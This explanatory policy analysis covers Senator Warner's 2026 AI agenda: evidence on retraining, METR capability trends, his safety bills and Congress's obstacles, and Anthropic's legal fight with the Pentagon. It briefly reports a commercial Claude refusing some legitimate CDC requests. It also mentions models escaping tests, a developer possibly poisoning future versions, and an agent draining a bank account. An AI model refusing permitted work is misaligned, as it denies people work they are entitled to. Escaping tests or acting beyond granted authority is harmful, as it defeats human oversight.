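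### What retraining did for workers who lost jobs to trade

Warner told the Hill and Valley Forum that government retraining programmes like Trade Adjustment Assistance "have mostly been bullshit". Four months later he proposed a fund that would spend much of its money on retraining. The case for that fund depends partly on whether his earlier criticism was correct.

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. A group of workers had to petition the government, which decided whether foreign competition was an important cause of the layoffs. If it approved the petition, each worker could get tuition for up to two years, and sometimes longer, as well as weekly payments equal to their unemployment benefits. Under the 2002 rules, these payments and ordinary unemployment benefits together lasted a year, and people in full-time training could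 get roughly another year.

The government approved none of the 26 applications it received in roughly the first six years of Trade Adjustment Assistance, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026). Congress loosened the rules in 1974, tightened the programme again under Ronald Reagan, and let it lapse in 2022. Only workers approved before it lapsed still get help.

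Early evaluations were discouraging. The research firm Mathematica compared people who joined in 1976 with laid-off workers who received only unemployment benefit, and found that the programme's services had done little to reduce participants' losses. A second Mathematica study, of people who joined in the late 1980s, found that training had not substantially raised their earnings within three years.

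Critics most often cite D'Amico and Schochet's evaluation for the Labor Department. It matched participants with similar unemployed workers who were not eligible and followed both groups for four years. In the fourth year, participants earned $3,300 less than the full comparison group, but about the same as those in it who had used up their unemployment benefit. The evaluation put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant, not counting any help the programme gave in winning support for free trade. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* that Congress should let the "costly and ineffective program" expire.

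Four years is a short time in which to judge training that can last two. The trainees also went back to looking for work during a deep recession, while many people in the comparison group had found jobs before it began. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, called the evaluation flawed and preferred a later study by the economist Benjamin Hyman, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*

Some of the officials who judged petitions were much more lenient than others, and which official a group got was largely a matter of luck. Hyman could therefore compare workers who were approved with similar workers who were not. Using records of 300,000 workers, he found that those approved earned $50,000 more over ten years, though they gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training. Their advantage had disappeared by the tenth year, but according to Leibenluft it faded only in states where training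 was short.

Hyman's study is more convincing than the matching study, because matching cannot remove every difference between people who choose two years of training and people who look for a job straight away. His result applies best to borderline petitions, on which two officials might disagree. It applies less well to factories that obviously closed because of imports, since either official would have approved their petitions.

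The programme's worst failure was reaching so few people. Leibenluft cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 started training annually. Warner was right to call it a failure, but probably wrong if he meant that the training itself was worthless. His own bill avoids one of the main obstacles by not requiring workers to prove why they lost their jobs.

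The fund would work through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal training law. A newer study, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), compared people who trained under the law with similar people who received only job-search help. Training raised the earnings of those from occupations highly exposed to AI by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter in 2022–24, mainly because they moved into less exposed occupations.

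An earlier version of the study found that people who trained for AI-intensive work gained 29% less than those who trained for more general work. So the evidence is stronger for Warner's nursing idea than for teaching office workers to use AI.

These gains may be overstated. The earlier version included only people with earnings in every quarter it examined, so it left out anyone who trained and found no job. It also followed people for only three quarters after they left the programme. The gains came mostly from years when employers were badly short of staff, so training might do much less for people in the labour market Warner predicts.

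### Whether this applies to graduates

The people who used Trade Adjustment Assistance were very different from the graduates Warner worries about. They were typically older, had less education than other jobseekers, and had lost well-paid jobs they had held for years. Such workers usually earn 15% to 25% less for the rest of their careers, a loss of about $220,000, according to The Hamilton Project (2023). Much of what they had learned was useful only to their old employer or industry, and no college course can replace it quickly.

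A new graduate has no such experience to lose. He has just shown over four years that he can learn in a classroom, and he has about forty years in which to benefit from further training. In D'Amico and Schochet's evaluation, younger participants were more likely than older ones to have caught up with the comparison group by the fourth year. Women who trained for health care or office work also did better than other trainees, although their choice of course may not have been the reason.

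But retraining is meant for workers whose skills employers no longer want, such as laid-off machinists. If Warner is right about law firms and banks, many graduates already have the skills those firms used to hire for but can't get a first job in which to gain experience. A second qualification helps them only if it leads to an occupation that still hires beginners, such as nursing. A business graduate who takes a course in data analysis may end up competing with even more applicants for a first job.

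That makes the grants to employers more promising for graduates than they look, but the bill would have to change. It directs those grants to workers whose jobs AI is likely to affect, which mostly means people who are already employed. Paying companies to hire and train beginners would address the shortage of first jobs more directly. Nobody has tested this on graduates whom AI has shut out of work, and the evidence on displaced factory workers can't establish whether it would help them. Companies might also take the money for people they were going to hire anyway.

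### Alternatives to retraining

The evidence for wage insurance is stronger than for most retraining. Wage insurance pays people who take a worse-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. In *The Case for Wage Insurance* (2007), the economist Robert LaLonde proposed moving money to it from existing programmes, including retraining, because they did too little for people whose new jobs paid much less.

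Trade Adjustment Assistance offered a version of wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. It covered up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years and required no training, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. *Wage Insurance* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that the program increased employment in the first two years and raised long-term earnings. It also reports that the government gained more than it spent, because people claimed fewer benefits and paid more tax. The study compared workers just above and just below the age limit and put the earnings gain at $18,000 over four years, according to Leibenluft.

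Warner's bill allows wage insurance only in trials. Wage insurance suits a 45-year-old analyst who loses her job much better than a 22-year-old graduate, who has no previous wage to insure. The government could use the typical starting salary for his degree instead, but it would then be insuring a wage he only expected, and many graduates take a modest first job even in good times.

Leibenluft would rather improve support for everyone who loses a job and give extra help to people AI hits especially hard. He thinks it would be perverse to treat a well-paid worker displaced by AI more generously than a low-paid one laid off for another reason. Warner's bill only partly follows this approach, because it gives priority to certain groups.

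Others would tax AI more directly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested to Axios in May 2025 that the government might take about 3% of what AI companies earn whenever someone uses their models, and redistribute it. That would raise $3 billion on revenue of $100 billion. Warner's bill rejects taxes on AI use. A tax on use would fall on both a hospital that uses AI to read scans and a bank that uses it to replace clerks. A tax on profits would avoid this, but would raise nothing from an AI company that is still losing money.

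Cash payments would reach people faster than training. Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund a trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients were two percentage points less likely to work than people who got $50 a month, and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. This effect is fairly small and would matter even less where there were no jobs to take. Giving the same amount to 500,000 unemployed graduates would cost $6 billion a year. It would pay their rent without giving them the experience they lack.

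The investor Marc Andreessen thinks none of this will be necessary. He argued in 2023 that people who fear mass unemployment wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work. When machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, which someone has to produce. This happened with earlier technologies, but the new jobs may come years later and go to different people. Trade with China made Americans richer on average, but many workers who lost their jobs to it never recovered their old earnings.

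### What AI companies have offered

AI companies have mostly offered training, much of it in using AI. Microsoft promised in July 2025 to give schools, colleges and charities more than $4 billion in money and technology over five years. Two months later OpenAI said it would certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. But Hyman, Lahey and colleagues' results suggest that many office workers would gain more by training for work that AI affects less.

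Warner told Kantrowitz that when he asked the industry to help pay for the transition, he got plenty of agreement but few specific ideas. Microsoft has strongly supported a bill by Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds to set up a commission on the future economy, according to a March 2026 statement from Warner's office. The commission would draw up a strategy for the transition, but supporting the bill does not commit Microsoft to paying for the transition.

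## Whether Congress can keep up with AI

Warner's plans for displaced workers depend on Congress, whose slowness made him say he was terrified. Whether Congress can keep up depends partly on how fast AI is changing.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI's pace is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the models. Models usually manage tasks that take a person a few minutes, and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results. One way to write the curve is:

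probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of completing the task.

In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

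Nearly eight and a half months passed between Warner's interview and early December, enough time for the length of task that the best models could handle to double about 2.3 times, or grow roughly fivefold. At that pace, it would grow about a hundredfold over the two years of a single Congress.

The fivefold figure comes from the trend, not from two direct measurements. Three weeks before the podcast, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Dividing 27 by 12 would be misleading because METR changed the tasks between the two measurements.

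METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single figure on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for mistakes in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, such as ignoring people who tried a task and failed. Individual time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If the doubling time were off by 10%, time horizons would still have grown about four to six times since the podcast. He could not rule out that METR biased the results by giving its harder tasks to more capable people.

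Even specialists have struggled to keep up. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. A senator who relied on that older trend would have expected them to grow by a factor of about two and a half between March and December, half of what the newer trend implies.

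### Why businesses change more slowly than models

This doesn't mean businesses were using AI five times as much. A time horizon is based on the model failing half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate from an accountant. If b in the formula is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes four out of five tasks only if they take a person less than about seven hours. For nine out of ten, the limit is three hours.

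METR's tasks also suit AI better than much office work does. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers. This is easy in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and hard where success is vague or slow to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

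In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared predictions based on METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google have published on how well AI performs in their own work. He found that the predicted time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A model predicted to manage a 33-hour task would manage about an hour of real work at OpenAI. Naam's predictions are partly extrapolated from a different index, so the gap doesn't prove that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But OpenAI and Google are two of the companies best able to use AI, so a law firm or a hospital would probably find the gap at least as wide.

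This helps explain why graduate unemployment had not jumped by the summer of 2026, despite the progress in AI. It also means Congress is more likely to be late with safety rules than with help for workers. AI can displace analysts only after thousands of employers have bought it, learned to trust it and reorganised their work, which leaves some time to build a retraining system. But a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous as soon as somebody misuses it or it escapes from a test.

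### What happened with social media

Warner cites social media as an example of what happens when Congress waits. He told the Senate in July that Congress had "largely stood on the sidelines" until the problems were obvious, according to his office.

Warner had earlier proposed several bills to regulate online platforms, none of which became law. In 2017 he, the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar proposed requiring online political advertisements to disclose who paid for them, as broadcast ones must. In 2019 he and Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, proposed banning large platforms from using designs that trick people into giving up their data. He and Josh Hawley proposed making platforms tell users what their data was worth, and the two of them and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed letting users take their data to a competitor.

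Warner told Kantrowitz that members put off whatever they find complicated. This is plausible for a subject that involves free speech, privacy and competition law, but it doesn't fully explain Congress's inaction. The Senate did act in July 2024, when it voted 91 to 3 for a bill on children's online safety, but the bill expired without a House vote.

A bill normally has to get through a committee in each chamber, be scheduled for debate, pass both chambers in the same form and get the president's signature. It usually also needs 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate. Opponents have to win at only one of these stages, so even if every member had understood social media perfectly, the companies would still have had a much easier task than Warner.

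The record from when his party controlled Congress is not very encouraging either. Warner's social media bills failed even though he chaired the Intelligence Committee from 2021 until January 2025 and Democrats held the White House and both chambers for the first two of those years.

### The AI laws that did pass

Congress has passed several laws on AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal research and contains a legal definition of AI that Warner uses in his bills. In December 2024 Congress wrote into law an Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid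 request.

None of these laws regulates how companies test frontier models or when they may release them. But they show two ways AI legislation can pass Congress. The first two passed as parts of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The Take It Down Act passed on its own because it dealt with one obvious harm that almost nobody would defend.

Congress has plenty of AI proposals. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. The next day, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill of their own.

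### Warner's bills

Warner introduced at least seven AI bills between the podcast and the November election, six of them on 21 July. The table lists these and the commission bill he had already introduced with the Republican Mike Rounds.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Set up a commission to plan for the economic effects of AI and other new technologies | Introduced |
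| Secure AI Development Act | Give the NSA access to frontier models before release | Introduced 21 July |
| National Workforce Transition Fund Act | Fund retraining by ending a tax break for AI data centres | Introduced 21 July |
| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act | Publish data centres' use of electricity and water, their backup generators and their distance from homes | Introduced 21 July |
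| Bill on data-centre tax breaks | Reserve faster tax deductions for data centres that meet efficiency standards | Introduced 21 July |
| Bill on abusive images | Verify that models cannot make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and ban the government from buying those that can | Introduced 21 July |
| Bill on scientific training | Help universities move students faster into doctoral programmes in AI and other critical technologies | Introduced 21 July |
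| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Set mandatory safety standards for frontier models | Introduced 24 September, blocked 29 September |

None of these bills has become law, and all will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Warner can reintroduce them, but they will have to go through the legislative process from the beginning.

In July, Warner promised a bill on the rights and responsibilities of AI agents, AI systems that act on a person's behalf, for example by shopping or booking travel. He also planned to bring back a bill requiring financial regulators to deal with AI-generated content that could disrupt markets, according to PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda* (2026). His bill with Hawley on reporting AI's effects on jobs was already before the Senate.

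The commission bill is the best evidence for Warner's pessimism. It has a Republican co-author and Microsoft's support, and it would not require companies to do anything. If Congress can't find time to set up a commission, it is unlikely to agree quickly on rules that cost companies money.

### From voluntary guidance to enforceable standards

Two of Warner's bills deal with the safety of frontier models, and the second is much stricter than the first.

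| | July bill | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Develops tests and recommends good practice | Sets standards that developers must follow |
| Access before release | 21 days, for the NSA | 45 days, for the board |
| Reports of incidents | Voluntary | Mandatory within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |
| Fines | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |

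The U.S. Senate's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), defines a frontier model as any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A new board would work out which abilities count and would have to revise its tests periodically. This approach is sensible because AI changes every few months, and Congress would not have to pass a new law each time.

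At least 21 days before releasing such a model, a company would have to give the NSA everything needed to run it, including its weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Companies that run power grids, banks and other critical services could then use the model in a secure environment to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The NSA would give the developer nonbinding advice. The bill provides no way to stop a release if a model turns out to be dangerous.

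Incident reports would be voluntary too. Warner said he had modelled them on aviation, where companies share near misses so that others can avoid the same mistake. Pilots and airlines have strong reasons to take part, since passengers avoid unsafe aircraft. An AI company about to sell shares to the public may see less benefit in reporting that its model broke out of a test.

The September bill, which Warner wrote with Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, would replace most of this advice with obligations. A permanent safety board in the Commerce Department would include independent technical experts and officials from several agencies, among them the NSA and the Treasury. The board would set standards for testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws without human prompting, and for securing the test sites.

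The board would also set standards for what information an AI agent can see, what tools it can use and how much it may do without asking. Gatz reports that developers would have to document the limits of each agent's authority. If an agent emptied a customer's bank account, investigators could at least establish whether it had gone beyond what its developer intended.

The board would have to see each frontier model at least 45 days before release. At the pace METR has measured, time horizons grow by about a third in 45 days. A model would therefore be slightly out of date when it reached the public, but most customers would hardly notice. The delay would matter more to companies racing for the lead, though the rule would apply equally to their American competitors.

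The fines may be too small to deter a large AI company. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $91 million, which is less than 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. Several violations at once would cost more, and a company that wants government contracts or is selling shares would have further reason to avoid being in breach. Even so, a company that expected to earn billions by releasing a model a month early might decide to pay the fine.

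### One objection

On the day Warner introduced the September bill, he told Virginia reporters that he would ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, without waiting for a committee to consider it. Under that procedure, a bill passes without a vote unless a senator objects. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing," he said of the request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*).

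Warner made the request on 29 September, a few hours before the White House released its voluntary accord with the AI companies. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, which was enough to stop the bill. The attempt carried little risk for Warner and put a Republican on record against mandatory safety standards five weeks before an election.

According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would rather give a role to "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he repeated that America was in a race with China. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was working with Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, on his own bill about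 catastrophic risks.

His point about authority is reasonable. The same board would write the standards and receive the models, and companies that broke its rules would face fines. An official who disliked a company could use these powers to cause it serious trouble. Warner himself had made a similar complaint about Pete Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic. Giving companies a quick appeal to a court would answer much of this objection without removing the standards.

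Schatz responded to the case for self-regulation by asking whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" (their first sales of shares to the public) would put safety ahead of their share price. This is a good question about the accord, but it doesn't answer Cruz, who said he was also drafting a law.

Warner told the Senate that he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress could stand still. That may well be true, but a majority could agree that Congress should act without agreeing on a bill. Hawley had called that same day for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was interested in some kind of certification, based partly on rules the companies thought they could work with. Cruz wanted a law that overrode the states. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting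 guardrails* (2026) had found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation.

The House was even less likely to act. Mike Johnson, its Republican speaker, had lunch with Trump and the AI executives that day and promised afterwards to "keep steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to any legislation.

According to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, Warner expected at the time that Congress would be away until after the election on 3 November. But the Senate had just passed two of his other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax authority. The Senate can still pass useful laws when few people object to them, but AI safety has become contentious.

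### What the midterms changed

The election gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a letter that they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper, 2026). Republicans will lose control of the committees and the timetable, so Cruz will no longer be able to stop the Commerce Committee from hearing a bill. He can still block requests for unanimous consent, as any senator can.

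The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails for AI quickly. The debate had become part of a contest for the party's Senate leadership, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer of New York.

In his letter, Hickenlooper told both candidates that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a plan for the first day. He wanted outside experts to evaluate models and clear rules to hold AI companies to account. He also suggested that the party consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable with little human involvement. Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reports that he also wants to race China in AI development while regulating frontier models as the government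 regulates nuclear weapons and aeroplanes.

Warner's main institutional proposal was a select committee on AI with the power and resources to help the Senate keep pace. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already called for one in September, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

Van Hollen said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes his three-part plan to move existing bipartisan bills through the Senate, set up a joint House-Senate committee and have existing committees investigate the industry more closely. He also wants to require independent evaluations, make developers liable for the risks they create and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advice until Republicans closed it in 1995.

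Reviving the old office would help with the lack of technical knowledge that Kantrowitz raised when he asked how many senators knew what Claude was. Members now get much of their technical information from the companies they are trying to regulate. The office's independent engineers could tell them whether a 45-day test would find anything, or whether a proposed standard was already obsolete.

A new committee is riskier. AI affects the work of every existing committee, so having one place to settle disputes could save months. But Congress could also lose that time to hearings while the older committees defended their jurisdiction. Schumer organised a series of AI forums in 2023. They led to a long list of priorities in 2024 but no law on the safety of frontier models. His spokesperson told *Newsweek* that he was working with incoming committee chairs on an agenda so that Democrats could "hit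 the ground running" in January.

Warner is in line to chair the Intelligence Committee again. The chairmanship matters more for his July bill than for his September one, because the committee oversees the NSA, which would test the models under the July bill. The September bill depends on the Commerce Department, which other committees oversee. The Intelligence Committee also writes an annual bill that often becomes law as part of the defence bill, which is how the provision for the NSA's AI centre became law. Trump's allies removed Warner's AI provisions from two of these annual bills, but that will be much harder without a majority in either chamber.

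### The president's veto

Even 56 seats are four short of the 60 votes the Senate usually needs to end debate. Hawley might supply one of the four, since he already supports mandatory testing. Cruz and Thune might supply others if the bill looked more like theirs, but they would probably want some limit on state AI laws in return. In March, Warner attacked the White House's plan to override state laws, which offered few federal safeguards in exchange. He might be more open to limiting state laws if he got enforceable testing.

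Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. In the Senate that is 67 senators if all of them vote, including at least 11 Republicans. Trump has shown little interest in mandatory rules. When reporters asked him in September why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He will be president until January 2029, so any law to help the graduates Warner expects to be unemployed in 2028 needs either his signature or many Republican votes.

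A veto is not certain. Trump signed the Take It Down Act, and his accord with the AI companies says it may eventually make sense to turn their promises into law. He would find it awkward to veto a bill that did little more than make those promises mandatory, especially if the companies supported it.

Congress has also passed an AI law over Trump's veto before. The 2020 act on AI research was part of a defence bill that he vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI, including that it didn't repeal the legal protection social media companies have for what their users post. Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. Republicans who would not defy him over AI were willing to do so over defence, so Warner's best chance of passing an AI law may be to include it in a bill on another subject.

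### Whether it is better to be slow

When Cruz objected to Warner's bill, he defended moving slowly on principle, telling the Senate that it should not make laws on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", Roll Call reported. He had a point about this bill, which Warner had introduced only five days earlier and which did not yet have a number.

Warner's July bill has some of the faults that extra time is meant to catch. It would require the NSA to use computing resources provided under President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. A company that broke the rule on early access would be fined daily until it received the NSA's "voluntary security guidance". The bill sets no deadline for the guidance, so the size of the fine could depend on how busy the agency was. Committee staff routinely correct mistakes like these, but a bill that passes by unanimous consent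 can skip the committee stage entirely.

Moving slowly can help Congress avoid mistakes that are hard to spot in a draft. If it had acted at once on Warner's old idea that everyone should learn to code, it might have spent billions teaching the wrong skill. It did nothing, which was better in this case. Delay also gave Warner's side time to organise before the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to stop the administration from overriding state AI laws.

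But delay also does harm, which is easy to overlook because nobody votes for it. Every month without a federal law gives the states more reason to write their own, so Congress is partly to blame for the patchwork of state laws Cruz complains about. Companies also build their businesses around the absence of rules, which gives them more to lose from new ones. By the time Congress took an interest in social media, the largest platforms were among the richest companies in the world and could afford to fight every bill.

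Waiting also doesn't guarantee careful lawmaking. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, within 45 days of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and has argued about it ever since. Schatz said in September that if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, the Senate should return to Washington to respond. Senators would then be writing rules in a few days, frightened and under pressure to be seen acting. Warner told the Senate that the worst national security failures often happen when the government recognises a threat but waits for a crisis to act.

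Congress could reduce the risk of a bad law without waiting. It could start with the parts that are easiest to reverse, such as requirements for incident reports and early access to models, and add the power to block a release only after learning from them. It could also make the law expire after three years unless members voted to renew it. At the current pace, the time horizons METR measures would grow about a thousandfold in those three years, so Congress would probably need to rewrite the law by then.

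## His fears about war, surveillance, elections and cyberattacks

When the podcast came out, American forces had been fighting Iran for nearly four weeks. The government was using AI in the war while Congress argued about how to regulate it, and the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude from its systems.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let the Pentagon use it even for offensive cyber operations, but banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person's approval. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but kept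 the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before anyone knew what AI could do with people's data.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating Claude as too dangerous for the military to use in one case and too important to do without in the other.

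Amodei refused on 26 February. In a statement that day, *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic* (2026), Senator Warner accused the Pentagon of trying to "bully a leading U.S. company". The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March.

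Hegseth's ban on contractors explains why Warner told the Big Technology Podcast that one man could now "write a death sentence" for an American technology company. Almost every major American company does some business with the Pentagon, including the cloud companies that Anthropic depends on. If they had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a customer, most would presumably keep the Pentagon.

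The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post: it kept Anthropic out of contracts for sensitive military systems, and the law behind it gave him no power over contractors' other business. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. But the California court suspended most of them in late March, leaving only a second designation under a different law, and Anthropic's valuation rose. So the designation alone was not a death sentence, though the ban on contractors might have been if it had not been in force for only about a month.

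### Whether a supplier's control is a risk

The Pentagon's reasons come mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction.

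No commander would want to call a software company during a battle. Another reason for Michael's distrust was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation.

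Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) makes the Pentagon's case more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that the military cannot plan with confidence if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. His argument gets some support from an incident in 2025, when a supplier's rules interfered with legitimate work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The commercial version of Claude, which the agency was using, refused some of its requests. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, and nobody suggested malice.

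Michael's technical claim was much weaker. Once Claude is installed on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off or see what people ask it. Government lawyers eventually stopped relying on Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it. This gives good but incomplete protection, because nobody can predict everything a model will do. The same is true of models from OpenAI and Google, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect.

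Warner objected to the punishment of Anthropic, and he was trying to persuade its competitors that they could be next. The Pentagon could have bought from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Warner never disputed its right to do that, and he accepted that any company working with the Pentagon has to make some accommodation.

### Warner's letters to six companies

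On 25 March, Warner and his colleagues wrote to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. According to Warner's office, all six had reportedly agreed in principle to "any lawful use" of their models. The senators asked which models the Pentagon had, whether anyone had trained or tested them for autonomous killing or bulk surveillance of Americans, and when the companies would tell Congress about unlawful use. They wanted answers by 3 April but, as members of the minority party, could not compel the companies to reply.

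One question was whether the contracts required a human "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises the system and can stop it. This is a weaker safeguard than the one Warner discussed in the podcast, a human in the loop, who has to approve a strike before it happens. If the system fires within seconds, a supervisor may not have time to stop it.

The last question was whether each company's policy allowed it to "second-guess" military decisions, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. The senators thought it reasonable for companies to set conditions for now, but wrote that Congress was ultimately responsible. Hegseth also thinks technology executives should not have the final say over war, but he and Warner disagree about whether the defence secretary should.

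### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. The courts' final rulings came a month apart.

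| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a military system | Any person who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
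| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A later chance was enough |
| Result | Court set aside the designation and the wider bans | Designation stands |

The California judge, Rita Lin, thought the government's behaviour showed that it did not really fear sabotage. The day after Hegseth made the designation final, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. The government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

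In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but ruled them irrelevant under the 2018 law. In response to the point about installed models, he noted that the Pentagon will need new versions, whose behavior Anthropic shapes through training. At the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, he worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

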